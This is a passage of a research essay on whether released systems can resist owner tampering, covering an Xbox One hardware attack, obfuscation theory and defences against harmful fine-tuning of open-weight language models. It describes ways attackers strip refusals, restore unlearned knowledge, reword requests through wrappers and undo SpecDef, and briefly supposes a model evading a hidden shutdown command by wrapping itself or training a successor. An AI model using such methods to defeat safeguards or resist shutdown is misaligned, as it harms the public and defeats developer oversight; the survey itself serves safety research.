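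The Xbox One's record of resisting hackers ended in 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss at the RE//verse conference. Bliss briefly collapses the chip's supply voltage so that the processor misses or garbles an instruction. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) describes the two glitches the attack needs in a single start-up. One skips the loop that sets up memory protection, and the other disrupts a copying operation so that the processor jumps to data the attacker controls. Gaasedelen could not see inside the chip, so he inferred the timing from traces of its power use and other faint signals. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that finding the right moments takes from about 100,000 to millions of restarts.

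TechSpot calls this the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware-level defences. That description does not rule out earlier attacks on the software layers, which Microsoft could fix with an update, whereas it cannot repair the boot ROM of a console already sold. However, TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* notes that the attack is limited to the original model and impractical for widespread use.

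Gaasedelen interfered with the verifier while it was running, so he did not need Microsoft's signing key. Enforcing integrity against an owner therefore requires both a signing key that the owner cannot learn and a verifier that the owner cannot disturb. The PlayStation 3 protected neither. The Xbox One kept its key secret and protected its verifier for about twelve years, which is a very good result for a device in the attacker's physical possession.

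### Refusing service to an altered machine

A company can also put the verifier somewhere the owner can't reach. For example, a game console has to connect to a server for online play, and the server can require an attestation before it lets the console join.

In a typical design, the console's hardware computes a hash h of each program as it starts. The server sends a fresh random number N, so that an old reply can't be reused, and the hardware replies with the hashes and a signature, Sign(device key; N, h). The server checks the signature and the number, and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. The owner can't alter these checks by modifying the console, because they run on the server. If any check fails, the server refuses the connection, and the company can permanently ban that console's key. The owner can still run altered software at home but can't use it to cheat against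 other players.

This again leaves a secret in hardware the customer holds. Someone who extracts the device key can make an altered machine report that it is intact, as TEE.fail showed with keys from Intel servers. Secure boot doesn't require a secret on the console, which needs only the public key to check a signature. The manufacturer can keep the private key in a guarded room. Sony lost its private key through careless arithmetic rather than a break-in.

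A system can sometimes protect integrity without a secret. A console's boot ROM could contain the hash of one permitted program and reject everything else, with no private key. But the manufacturer could then never release an update or a new game. A private key lets the manufacturer approve new software after the console has left the factory, and anyone who learns the key can do the same. Integrity therefore depends on confidentiality in any system that must accept future changes from one party and reject them from everyone else.

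### How far integrity mirrors confidentiality

Computer scientists have often treated integrity as the inverse of confidentiality. If that were right, the record of keeping secrets from holders would be a fairly direct guide to how well they can be stopped from making changes.

The idea goes back to MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force. Biba defined integrity as a guarantee that a system will perform as its creator intended, which is close to what a model's developer wants. Military computers already had secrecy rules that gave each program and file a level. Biba added integrity levels, with the rules reversed.

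| | A program may read | A program may change |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy rules | Files at its own level or below | Files at its own level or above |
| Biba's strict integrity rules | Files at its own level or above | Files at its own level or below |

The secrecy rules stop information from flowing down from secret files to public ones, and the integrity rules stop it from flowing up from unreliable files to important ones. Biba shows why a computer needs both with the example of a database of transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, but a malicious change could ruin military logistics in an emergency, so no single level would suit both its secrecy and its integrity.

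In 2010, Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, tried to turn this symmetry into measurements. Researchers already measured leakage, the number of bits that a program's public output reveals about its secret input:

L = I(secret input; public output | public input),

where I(X; Y | Z) is how much Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. Replacing "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted" gives a measure of what they call contamination:

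C = I(untrusted input; trusted output | trusted input).

Suppose a program takes one bit from a user and one random bit from an attacker, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The user can work out the attacker's bit from the output and their own bit. One bit of untrusted information has reached the output, so the contamination is one bit. So far, the symmetry between protecting secrets and preventing modification holds.

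The duality breaks down for a different kind of damage, which Clarkson and Schneider call suppression. If the program was supposed to report the user's bit unchanged, someone who sees only the output has learned nothing about that bit. Program suppression measures this loss as H(correct output | actual output), the uncertainty that remains about what the program should have produced. It can occur without an attacker, for example when random noise garbles the answer. Reversing the labels gives the amount that a public output fails to reveal about the correct public output, which has no bearing on whether a secret leaked. Clarkson and Schneider conclude that "the Biba duality goes only so far". The journal version, *Quantification of integrity* (2014), makes the slightly more cautious claim that suppression has no "interesting" counterpart in confidentiality.

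The two properties can conflict. Clarkson and Schneider prove that when a program releases part of a secret record, leakage and suppression add up to a constant, so each additional bit kept private is a bit of accuracy lost. If someone's year of birth is already known, publishing their full date of birth leaks about 8.5 bits and suppresses none, while publishing only the month leaks about 3.6 bits and suppresses about 4.9.

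Suppression is the more relevant measure for a model's safeguards, because a safeguard is part of a specification of what the model should do. The definition of suppression includes a receiver who sees the actual output but is interested in the correct one. The clinic is such a receiver, but a person who has removed a model's refusals is not, because they were trying to get rid of the output the developer considers correct.

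Biba's symmetry also depends on a reference monitor, a part of the system that controls every access, that nobody can tamper with and whose behaviour has been proven correct. On a military computer, the same monitor can enforce the rules for both reading and writing. An attacker who has the file on their own computer can do without the monitor, so it cannot enforce either set of rules there. Encryption can still keep the file secret, provided that the key is elsewhere, but a signature does not stop the attacker from altering the file.

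Biba considered a scheme that works somewhat like a signature. Any program could change any file, but a change by a less trustworthy program would lower the file's integrity level. He observed that this revealed improper changes without preventing them, and thought it ill-suited to a computer system.

### Who has to accept the result

Detecting a change is enough when the attacker needs someone else to accept the altered thing, because the verifier can then withhold something the attacker wants. A forger needs the bank to honour a payment, a cheat needs the game server to open a connection, and the person who tampered with the clinic's model needs the clinic to use it. Secure boot creates the same need artificially by making the owner depend on a chip the owner does not control.

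Someone who alters an open-weight model to get help with a weapon wants only the model's answer, which they can read on their own computer. A website can refuse to host the altered file, and a cloud company can refuse to run it, which may hinder people who depend on those services. Neither can control a copy on a private computer. To protect that copy, the developer would need a model that stops being useful when someone alters it, even if nobody checks for changes.

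## Whether a program can be published so that it cannot be usefully altered

Cryptographers have asked whether this kind of protection is possible for computer programs in general. *Non-Malleable Obfuscation* (Canetti and Varia, 2009) gives two definitions of a program that resists alteration, and methods for building a few very simple ones. A program is non-malleable if having its code helps someone make a related program no more than being able to run it would. Both definitions extend an older one that covers only secrecy.

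### A program in a sealed box

An obfuscator scrambles a program's code without changing what the program does. Anyone who has the program can still run it and watch what it does, so the most an obfuscator could reasonably guarantee is that the code reveals nothing more than that. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2012) calls this the virtual black-box property, because someone with the code is no better off than someone who has the program in a sealed box and can only enter inputs and read outputs.

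The exact definition compares an attacker, A, with a simulator, S. The attacker reads the obfuscated code O(C) of a program C and answers a yes-or-no question about it. The simulator has to answer the same question using only the sealed box. The property holds if for every attacker there is a simulator such that

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]| ≤ α,

where 1 means "yes", S^C means that S can run C but not read it, and α is a number that quickly becomes negligible as programs get larger. Both A and S have to finish in a feasible amount of time.

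Canetti and Varia give the example of three graduate students, Alice, Bob and Charles, who share an office computer. The network administrator writes a login program that accepts their three passwords and rejects everything else. The students can read the program's code, so the administrator obfuscates it. If the obfuscator has the virtual black-box property, reading the code helps an attacker no more than running the program, which only allows guessing passwords one at a time.

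### How Alice removes Bob

The students also fully control the computer, so they can change the login program. Suppose Alice wants to lock Bob out without affecting Charles.

One way to obfuscate the login program is to write three small obfuscated programs, each of which accepts one password, and try every input on all three. This hides the passwords as well as the small programs do. But Alice can see where each small program begins and ends. She enters her password to find which one accepts it, then deletes one of the other two. If they are in random order, she has an even chance of removing Bob's without learning his password.

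She couldn't do this with a sealed box. She could write a new program that accepts only her own password, but it would lock Charles out too. To exclude only Bob, she would need a program that blocks his password and passes every other input to the box, and she can't write that without knowing his password.

The virtual black-box property doesn't prevent Alice's attack because it covers only attackers who produce a single yes-or-no answer, and Alice produces a program. The property keeps Bob's password confidential but does not protect the integrity of his access.

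Letting the attacker and the simulator produce outputs of any length would not repair the definition, because the attacker could then output the code it received. The simulator has no access to that code and usually can't produce a program that does the same thing, so no program worth obfuscating could meet the definition.

### Functional non-malleability

Canetti and Varia solve this by letting the simulator build the sealed box into the program it outputs. If the attacker returns the original code, the simulator can match it with a program that passes every input to the box.

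They use a test, E(C, D), to decide whether a new program D is a successful alteration of C. For Alice's attack, E would return 1 if D accepts her and Charles but not Bob. An obfuscator is functionally non-malleable if for every attacker there is a simulator such that, for every test E that a computer can evaluate efficiently, these two probabilities are almost equal:

- Pr[A(O(C), z) outputs a program P equivalent to some D with E(C, D) = 1]
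- Pr[S^C(z) outputs a program Q such that Q^C is equivalent to some D with E(C, D) = 1]

Here z is whatever the attacker already knows, such as Alice's own password. Two programs are "equivalent" if they give the same output for every input. Q^C is the simulator's program with the box inside it. D must belong to a family of programs chosen in advance, such as all programs that accept up to three passwords. The test is applied to D, which lists its passwords openly, because the test couldn't extract them from obfuscated code.

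Under this definition, Alice has only a negligible chance of removing Bob alone. *Studies in program obfuscation* (Varia, 2010) compares the guarantee to tamper-proof hardware. However, the family can't include all programs. Canetti and Varia show that if it did, an attacker could again succeed by handing back the code it received, which the simulator couldn't match.

### Why nobody can forbid a wrapper

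Canetti and Varia also describe a prank. Alice wants the computer to accept her officemates' passwords only after the words "Alice is great". She writes a short program that checks for those words, removes them and sends the rest to the administrator's login program. She doesn't need to know anyone else's password or change the login program.

Functional non-malleability permits this because the simulator could do the same with a sealed box. No other definition could prevent it, since anyone who can run a program can write a wrapper, a second program that changes the first one's input or output. A wrapper can be harmful. Alice's could just as easily record every password that her officemates type.

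The administrator can't prevent the prank, but she can notice it, since the new login program looks nothing like one she would have made. Verifiable non-malleability uses this by adding a public checking procedure, V. The attacker now succeeds only with a program that differs from the original, passes V and satisfies the test E. The simulator's program also has to pass V, and it can no longer contain the sealed box. A wrapper therefore counts as an attack, and a good V will reject it. Varia compares this to tamper-evident hardware.

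| What Alice tries to do | Virtual black box | Functional non-malleability | Verifiable non-malleability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn Bob's password | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Remove Bob but keep Charles | Does not cover it | Prevents it | Reveals it to anyone who checks |
| Add the "Alice is great" wrapper | Does not cover it | Allows it | Reveals it to anyone who checks |

### A program that signs itself

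The administrator could sign the login program with her own key, but everyone who checked it would need a trustworthy copy of her public key. Canetti and Varia wanted a check that works the same way whoever publishes the program, so they had the obfuscator create a new pair of keys for each program:

1. It generates a private key s and a public key v, to be used only once.
2. For each password wᵢ, it picks a random number rᵢ and computes tᵢ = R(wᵢ, rᵢ, v), where R is a public function that works like a hash.
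3. It signs the list of results, σ = Sign(s; t₁, t₂, t₃).
4. It outputs a program that contains the rᵢ, the tᵢ, v and σ, but not s. The program accepts an input x if R(x, rᵢ, v) = tᵢ for some i.

If Alice changes Bob's entry, the signature no longer matches the list. She can create her own pair of keys and sign the new list, but the program will then contain a different v, and Charles's entry was computed with the old one. She would need Charles's password to recompute his entry.

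Self-signing makes Alice's change detectable, but the altered program still works. The login step doesn't check σ, so if nobody runs V, Alice can overwrite Bob's entry with a random number and the program will still accept her and Charles. Self-signing therefore provides only verifiable non-malleability.

For functional non-malleability, Canetti and Varia needed a different construction, which they call a "house of cards". It links the passwords so that changing the code destroys information about all of them. Of their results, this is the closest to what a model's developer wants, because the altered program stops being useful even if nobody checks it.

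### What they managed to build

These constructions are all for programs that accept a small, fixed number of inputs. For a single password w, the program stores a random number r and t = R(w, r), which satisfies both definitions. For several passwords, the house of cards satisfies the functional definition, self-signing satisfies the verifiable one, and signing the house of cards satisfies both.

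The proofs assume that R is a random oracle, an imaginary public function whose outputs are truly random. A real program has to use an ordinary hash function instead, so the proofs don't automatically apply to it.

Canetti and Varia also give a construction without a random oracle, in which everyone trusts a published string of random bits. The program comes with a proof that its maker knows the password, but the proof doesn't reveal it. An attacker who alters the program needs a new proof and can't make one without knowing the new password.

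The guarantee is weaker, however, and covers an alteration only if one could list every possible original from the result. It covers adding one to a password, because only one original gives that result. It doesn't cover keeping only the first letter, because far too many passwords start with that letter to list, or Alice's removal of Bob, because his password could have been almost anything.

Fenteany and Fuller (2018), in *Same Point Composable and Nonmalleable Obfuscated Point Functions*, report that Komargodski and Yogev later built a single-password version that doesn't need the published string, but that one step in their proof is false.

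### The impossibility theorem

Canetti and Varia prove that both kinds of non-malleability imply the virtual black-box property. An attacker who can produce programs can answer a yes-or-no question by producing one program for "yes" and another for "no". Any proof that the virtual black-box property is impossible therefore also applies to non-malleability.

Barak and colleagues had already found such a proof. They choose two long random strings, a and b, and define two programs. Program C outputs b on input a and zeros on any other input. Program D takes a program as input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b.

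Someone who has the code of both can give C to D and get a 1, however well C is obfuscated, because obfuscation doesn't change what a program does. Someone with two sealed boxes can't give C's code to D and has almost no chance of guessing a, so they will almost certainly see only zeros. They therefore can't distinguish C from a program that always outputs zeros, though someone with the code can.

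Barak and colleagues extend the argument to a single program and conclude that no obfuscator can give every program the virtual black-box property. For some programs, anyone with a working version can reconstruct the entire original source code.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out obfuscating particular kinds of useful program, such as the login program. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", but restricting the method to simple calculations doesn't avoid it. Under standard assumptions, the counterexample also works for shallow circuits of threshold gates, which add up their inputs much as the units of a small neural network do.

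The theorem also does not rule out weaker guarantees, such as indistinguishability obfuscation. This requires only that, if two programs of the same size do exactly the same thing, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Barak and colleagues prove that an efficient obfuscator of this kind hides the differences between programs essentially as well as any other obfuscator could.

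Others later found ways to build such an obfuscator, but at first the obfuscated programs were enormous. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), their size in one early line of work grew as s^10.92, where s is the size of the original program, so doubling the original made the result about 1,900 times as large. A later improvement reduced the growth to s^5, so doubling the original made the result 32 times as large. With some recent methods, the obfuscated program grows almost in proportion to the original, provided that there is a short proof that the two programs being compared are equivalent.

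Cheng and colleagues prove that indistinguishability obfuscation for AI models would be enough to build their locked model, because nobody could then remove the check for a permission token.

The theorem covers only software, so hardware offers another way around it. *HOP* (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that uses secure hardware to get a black-box guarantee for general programs. The guarantee depends on the hardware resisting attacks by its owner, and the enclaves attacked in 2025 failed to do so.

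### Detecting alterations to more complex programs

Indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't necessarily prevent alteration. *COA-Secure Obfuscation and Applications*, by Canetti, Chakraborty and colleagues, gives the example of a program that contains a secret key k. An attacker might be able to turn the obfuscated program into one that uses k + 1 without learning k.

"COA-Secure Obfuscation and Applications" (2022) extends protection against alteration well beyond password programs. COA stands for "chosen obfuscation attacks". Earlier definitions relied on a comparison with a simulator, which made them subject to the impossibility theorem. The paper instead defines security as a game. The attacker receives an obfuscated version of one of two programs that are practically impossible to tell apart by running them, and has to say which it is. The attacker can also submit any other obfuscated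 program that passes a public verification step and receive its plain source code.

If an attacker could turn the program it received into a related one that passed verification, it could win the game. It would submit the altered version, read its source code and work out which program it had started with. So if no attacker can win, nobody can alter the program in this way and still pass verification. Canetti and colleagues show how to achieve this, assuming that strong forms of indistinguishability obfuscation and of some standard cryptography exist.

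They use the method to mark programs. Any program that passes verification and has a specified relationship to the marked original must carry the same mark, and anyone can check this without a key. They say that this doesn't prevent people from creating "jail-broken programs" and only makes such programs detectable. The result is a much more general form of verifiable non-malleability, but it does not provide functional non-malleability, which is needed against someone who alters a model in private.

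### From login programs to language models

Neither version of Canetti's work deals with language models, so applying the definitions to them is an inference rather than a theorem. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning, steering (changing the model's internal calculations as it runs), editing and pruning (removing some of its parameters) among the ways to tamper with an open-weight model. If a developer somehow published a functionally non-malleable model, none of these would achieve more than an attacker could by asking it questions and building programs around it. The attacker would be much like a customer using a model on the developer's servers, except that the developer couldn't monitor the questions or cut off access. This would still be far better protection than today's open-weight models have.

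Like an encrypted model, however, this one would no longer be open-weight in any useful sense, because functional non-malleability implies the virtual black-box property. Protecting a model's integrity under this definition also means keeping its workings confidential, because the definition covers every possible alteration. A narrower guarantee, that nobody could restore one particular ability, might leave the parameters readable.

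Wrappers are a more serious problem for a model than for a login program. A wrapper around the login program can't make it reveal Bob's password, but a wrapper around a model might reword a refused request, split it into innocent-looking parts, or supply knowledge the model lacks. Tse and colleagues note that even successful unlearning appears insufficient for models that learn well from their prompts, since a user can put the removed information back in the prompt. Non-malleability allows all of this, because none of it requires looking inside the model.

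The sealed-box standard also offers less protection when the box's answers reveal so much. The login program rejects nearly every guess, so an attacker learns almost nothing from it, whereas a model gives a useful answer to most questions. As with an encrypted model, an attacker can train a copy on those answers. If the original refuses to discuss weapons, its answers won't teach the copy about them, but the attacker can fine-tune the copy on material from elsewhere. How much this helps the attacker depends on how much better the copy is than other unprotected models they could start with.

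Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* raises both problems for a different safeguard, a secret shutdown command hidden in a model's parameters. Even if the model could never find the command, it might surround itself with a wrapper that intercepts the command, or train a second model without it.

A guarantee against all related programs would also prevent useful fine-tuning, though users could still adapt the model with prompts and wrappers. A developer would prefer to block only the harmful changes, which requires a test E that identifies them. For the login program, E only has to check whether a list contains Bob's password. For a model, E would have to check whether any of an enormous number of possible conversations gives real help with a weapon, and no known test can do that reliably.

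Finally, the definitions require that attackers have almost no chance of success in any feasible amount of time, a much stricter standard than the tamper resistance that developers of open-weight models aim for. Removing dangerous information doesn't guarantee even this weaker resistance. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that two models can contain the same amount of information about harmful data and still respond differently to further training. A related open research problem on Aaronson's list is how to define a hidden command that a model could not remove without losing abilities it would otherwise keep.

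## What it means for a released model to resist modification

To compare safeguards by what they cost to remove, developers first have to settle what counts as a successful attack. Let θ stand for the released parameters and a(θ) for the parameters after an attack a. Let h measure how much harmful help a model gives, and u its general ability. The attack succeeds if

h(a(θ)) ≥ φ and u(a(θ)) ≥ (1 − τ) · u(θ),

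where φ is the level of harmful help that counts as a break, and τ is the share of general ability that the attacker can afford to lose. The model's tamper resistance is the cost of the cheapest attack that meets both conditions.

Researchers mostly measure the effort needed to modify a model by counting training steps. Step counts are easy to compare, but a step takes longer on a larger model, and the count doesn't include the work of finding data. Researchers usually leave out attackers who could afford to train a model from scratch, because those attackers don't need someone else's model.

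Because the definition refers to the cheapest attack, a developer who blocks twenty-five kinds of attack has gained little if a twenty-sixth is easy.

### Four requirements

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), by Domenic Rosati, Jan Wehner and others, calls a model "immunized" if it meets four conditions:

1. Resistance: harmful training fails or takes much longer. This covers both teaching the model a new harmful task and stripping out its refusals.
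2. Stability: the model performs as well as before on ordinary tasks.
3. Generalisation: the defence works against harmful data that the developer did not use to build it. A defence built with examples of abusive text, for instance, should also hold when an attacker trains on answers to dangerous questions.
4. Trainability: harmless fine-tuning takes about as many steps as it would on an undefended model.

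*Representation Noising* (2024), by many of the same people, expresses the first condition in terms of training steps. The developer should maximise the minimum number of steps an attack needs to succeed, where success means passing a threshold the developer has chosen on some measure of safety.

Some of these conditions are easy to meet if the others are ignored. A developer could get perfect resistance by replacing the parameters with random numbers, or perfect stability and trainability by releasing the model with no defence. Resistance and trainability are the hardest pair to combine, because someone training the model to translate and an attacker use the same procedure on different data. Rosati and Wehner's group made trainability optional, since a model that nobody can train still resists harmful training.

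These conditions are harder for a developer to check than a digital signature, which any change to the bits invalidates. A rule about a model's behavior has to permit nearly all changes to the bits and forbid only those that produce a model willing and able to give a certain kind of help, in any wording and any language. Nobody can try every possible conversation, so researchers test a sample and rely on indirect measures.

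One common measure is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous material, but not the dangerous material itself. Another measure, StrongREJECT, uses a second model to score answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are, though a convincing answer can still be wrong.

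Such measures agree only partly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared increases in StrongREJECT scores with increases on three other safety tests. The correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two groups using different tests could therefore run the same attack on the same model and disagree about whether it had succeeded.

### Training a model against simulated attacks

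The best-known attempt to meet these conditions is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed around a simple idea. If attackers are going to fine-tune the model, the developer can fine-tune it the same way before release and train it to withstand the result:

1. The developer applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning.
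2. The developer copies the model and attacks the copy by fine-tuning it on harmful data for 64 steps.
3. The developer measures how well the safeguard survived in the copy.
4. The developer adjusts the original so that the next copy should survive better, while keeping its ordinary abilities.

For the WMDP subjects, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the last three steps 750 times. The training looks for parameters θ that minimise

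λ_TR · E[L_TR(a(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

L_TR(a(θ)) is a safety loss, which is high when the safeguard has failed in the attacked model a(θ). E averages that loss over a set of simulated attacks. L_retain is a penalty for losing ordinary ability. It combines the model's error on ordinary text with how far its internal calculations on that text have drifted since the first safeguard. The two λs set the weight of each term. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues gave the safety term four times the weight of L_retain.

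Doing the fourth step exactly would require tracing how every small change to the original model affects the attacked copy 64 training steps later, which takes far too much computation. The method instead calculates which adjustment would help the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

The choice of safety loss mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious choice, rewarding the model for keeping the attacker's error high, the model learned to make the error explode during the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got much better results by rewarding the attacked model for being uncertain, meaning that it spread its guesses over many possible next words. With this loss, the defence eventually held for the whole simulated attack.

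They then tested the finished biology model against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Random guessing would score 25% on the WMDP questions.

| | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack (average) | Ordinary knowledge before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

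In chemistry and computer security, the TAR models averaged 27.1% and 28.6% accuracy after attack, close to random guessing. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against a TAR model and 72.5% against one with ordinary refusal training.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR reduced ordinary knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. They also found that it held up unevenly against methods that fine-tune only a small set of parameters, and against some learning rates (η, which sets the size of each step) that were not used in its training.

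An average over attacks can hide a serious weakness. If 25 attacks leave a model with a score of 30% and one raises it to 70%, the average is about 31.5%, which looks like a success, but an attacker would use the one that works. TAR's objective has the same limitation, because it minimises an average over the attacks the developer thought of, while tamper resistance depends on the easiest successful attack anyone can find.

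### What later tests found

Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues soon re-evaluated defences of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Casper and colleagues cite it, with other studies, for three findings: results are sensitive to the exact settings of the attack, a safeguard that resists one attack can fail against another, and models whose safeguards withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

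Papers introducing a defence often claim that it resists training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues know of no independent test in which a defence withstood more than several hundred training steps.

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make such comparisons systematic. They tested 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. They used nine kinds of attack, most of which fine-tuned the model on harmful or harmless data. One altered the model's internal values as it ran. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that gave the highest StrongREJECT score without lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge by more than a tenth.

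The limit on lost ability matters because, without it, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%. The damaged model complied with harmful requests but probably couldn't have helped much with them.

Even with the limit, every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The TAR version of Llama did somewhat better than the undefended one, with a worst score 0.12 lower, but it scored only 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original. About 8 points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

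In a second experiment, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences themselves to three models. Four defences left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended result on the two models for which the paper reports that comparison. Two others cut the Llama models' knowledge scores from around 40% to below 10%, but the average score after attacks was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

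These tests mainly concern refusals in fairly small models. Preliminary attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters succeeded about as well, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. The tests don't measure how hard it is to restore knowledge that a developer has tried to remove.

That is the subject of an experiment by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They took versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had gone through unlearning or a similar defence and fine-tuned them on biology until they answered more than 60% of the WMDP biology questions. They repeated the attack at five learning rates, with a limit of about 510 steps. A selection of the results shows how much the choice of rate matters:

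| Defence | Score before attack | Steps to pass 60%, lowest rate | Steps to pass 60%, best rate for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | Did not pass | 23 |
| Representation Noising | 33% | Did not pass | 30 |
| NPO | 28% | Did not pass | 40 |
| TAR | 29% | Did not pass | 66 |

Someone who tested only the lowest rate would conclude that four of these five defences had worked. TAR had barely moved from its starting score after 510 steps at that rate, but it reached 60% in 66 steps at a better one. The defences did increase the number of steps needed, and TAR increased it more than the others listed here, although the undefended model began much closer to 60% and so had less far to go.

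How much the increase matters depends on the cost of each step. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At those prices, the difference between 10 steps and 66 would hardly affect anyone's decision to attack a model. But they leave open whether the difficulty of obtaining suitable data could hinder attackers.

### Stronger simulated attacks

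Some developers of newer defences argue that earlier simulations were too short. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June by a group based mainly at Tsinghua University, introduces a method called PATCHER that simulates attacks of 300 steps. Running an attack that long before every adjustment would be too slow, so PATCHER records how far the attack moved the parameters and reuses that displacement, δ, for up to 1,000 adjustments. It minimises

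α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ),

where L is the error on examples of safe answers. The first term asks the model to answer safely after the attack, the second asks it to answer safely before, and α sets the balance. Training with PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety fine-tuning, or 1.55 times as long when the attack and defence ran in parallel.

In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned a defended model with 1.5 billion parameters for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The model then complied with 18.2% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety fine-tuning. The defended model could still learn mathematics.

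PATCHER's protection weakened when the harmful examples came from a source that was not used in its training. With one such source, compliance was 71.4%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Both results suggest that PATCHER does poorly on the third requirement, generalisation.

A TAR model in the same experiments complied with 91.2% of the requests in the main test, so it did worse than a model with no special defence. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported the opposite, and TamperBench found a small benefit on one model in three. The groups used different models, attacks and versions of the method. PATCHER's good results are similarly uncertain until outsiders have attacked it as thoroughly as they have attacked TAR.

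The easiest attack may also involve no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tests three open-weight models against users who change no parameters and only manipulate the prompt or the model's internal values while it runs. One of the models had a safeguard designed to make it destroy itself under harmful fine-tuning, and another had safety built into its pre-training. Rates of harmful answers still rose substantially. A defence can therefore provide little resistance overall, however many training steps it requires, because the attacker can skip the training.

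### Making the model impossible to train

The defences so far work by trial and error, and nobody can say in advance how many training steps they will add. Rosati and colleagues wanted a defence with a mathematical guarantee, so they studied what determines how fast a model trains.

If the error curves sharply, a long training step overshoots the lowest point and can leave the model worse off than before. The stronger the curvature, the shorter the steps have to be. In the simplest case, where the error surface is a smooth bowl, the best method that uses only the slope is sure to get within ε of the lowest error after about

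√(2Ld²/ε) − 1

steps. L is the greatest curvature, and d is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. Increasing L a million times raises this number about a thousand times.

A developer can increase the curvature without changing what the model does. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, v and w, and multiplies its input first by v and then by w. If both are 1, the output equals the input. If the developer changes w to 1,000 and v to 0.001, the output is still the same. But adding 0.001 to v now doubles the output, whereas before the change it would have raised it by only 0.1%. If the error is the squared difference between the output and the right answer, the curvature for v is proportional to w², so it is now a million times as large.

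Rosati and colleagues call their version of this Spectral Deformation, or SpecDef. A layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, which stretches the list by different amounts, called singular values, in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest ones by a factor α and inserts a second layer that shrinks the result by the same factor. In most of the experiments, they did this to 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 20 billion parameters, took less than 15 seconds.

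Scores on standard tests moved by about one percentage point at most, even with α at one billion. Fine-tuning, however, failed. With α at 10,000, the unlearned Llama model collapsed after about ten steps at every learning rate and scored around 20% on the biology questions, which is worse than guessing. A model counted as collapsed once a standard measure of how badly it predicts text had doubled. An attacker can try a much lower learning rate, but eventually the steps become too small to change the numbers the computer stores. Three training methods designed to cope with curvature also failed once α was high enough.

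Small values of α can backfire. They make the slope steeper without making the steps unstable, which may speed up the attack.

SpecDef does very well on resistance and stability but completely fails on trainability, because it blocks training on every kind of data. Neither an attacker with weapons data nor a hospital with medical notes could fine-tune the model.

Others have tried to slow only the harmful training. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) does this for a simplified case in which the model and the attacker's addition to it are both linear, meaning that they only multiply and add. The condition number is the ratio between the greatest and the least curvature of the training loss. When it is high, training is slow, because steps small enough for the most curved direction make little progress in the least curved one. The method therefore aims for a high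 condition number on the harmful task and a low one on other tasks.

Results are more modest for language models, which are not linear. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a method called BECON against fine-tuning on harmful instructions and concludes that it "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". Stronger resistance also came with lower overall performance.

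### What it costs to undo

Anyone who notices the layers that SpecDef adds can undo the defence by combining each one with its neighbour, just as 1,000 and 0.001 multiply back to 1. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They did not try to disguise the layers, because they had found an attack that would work even if the developer hid them.

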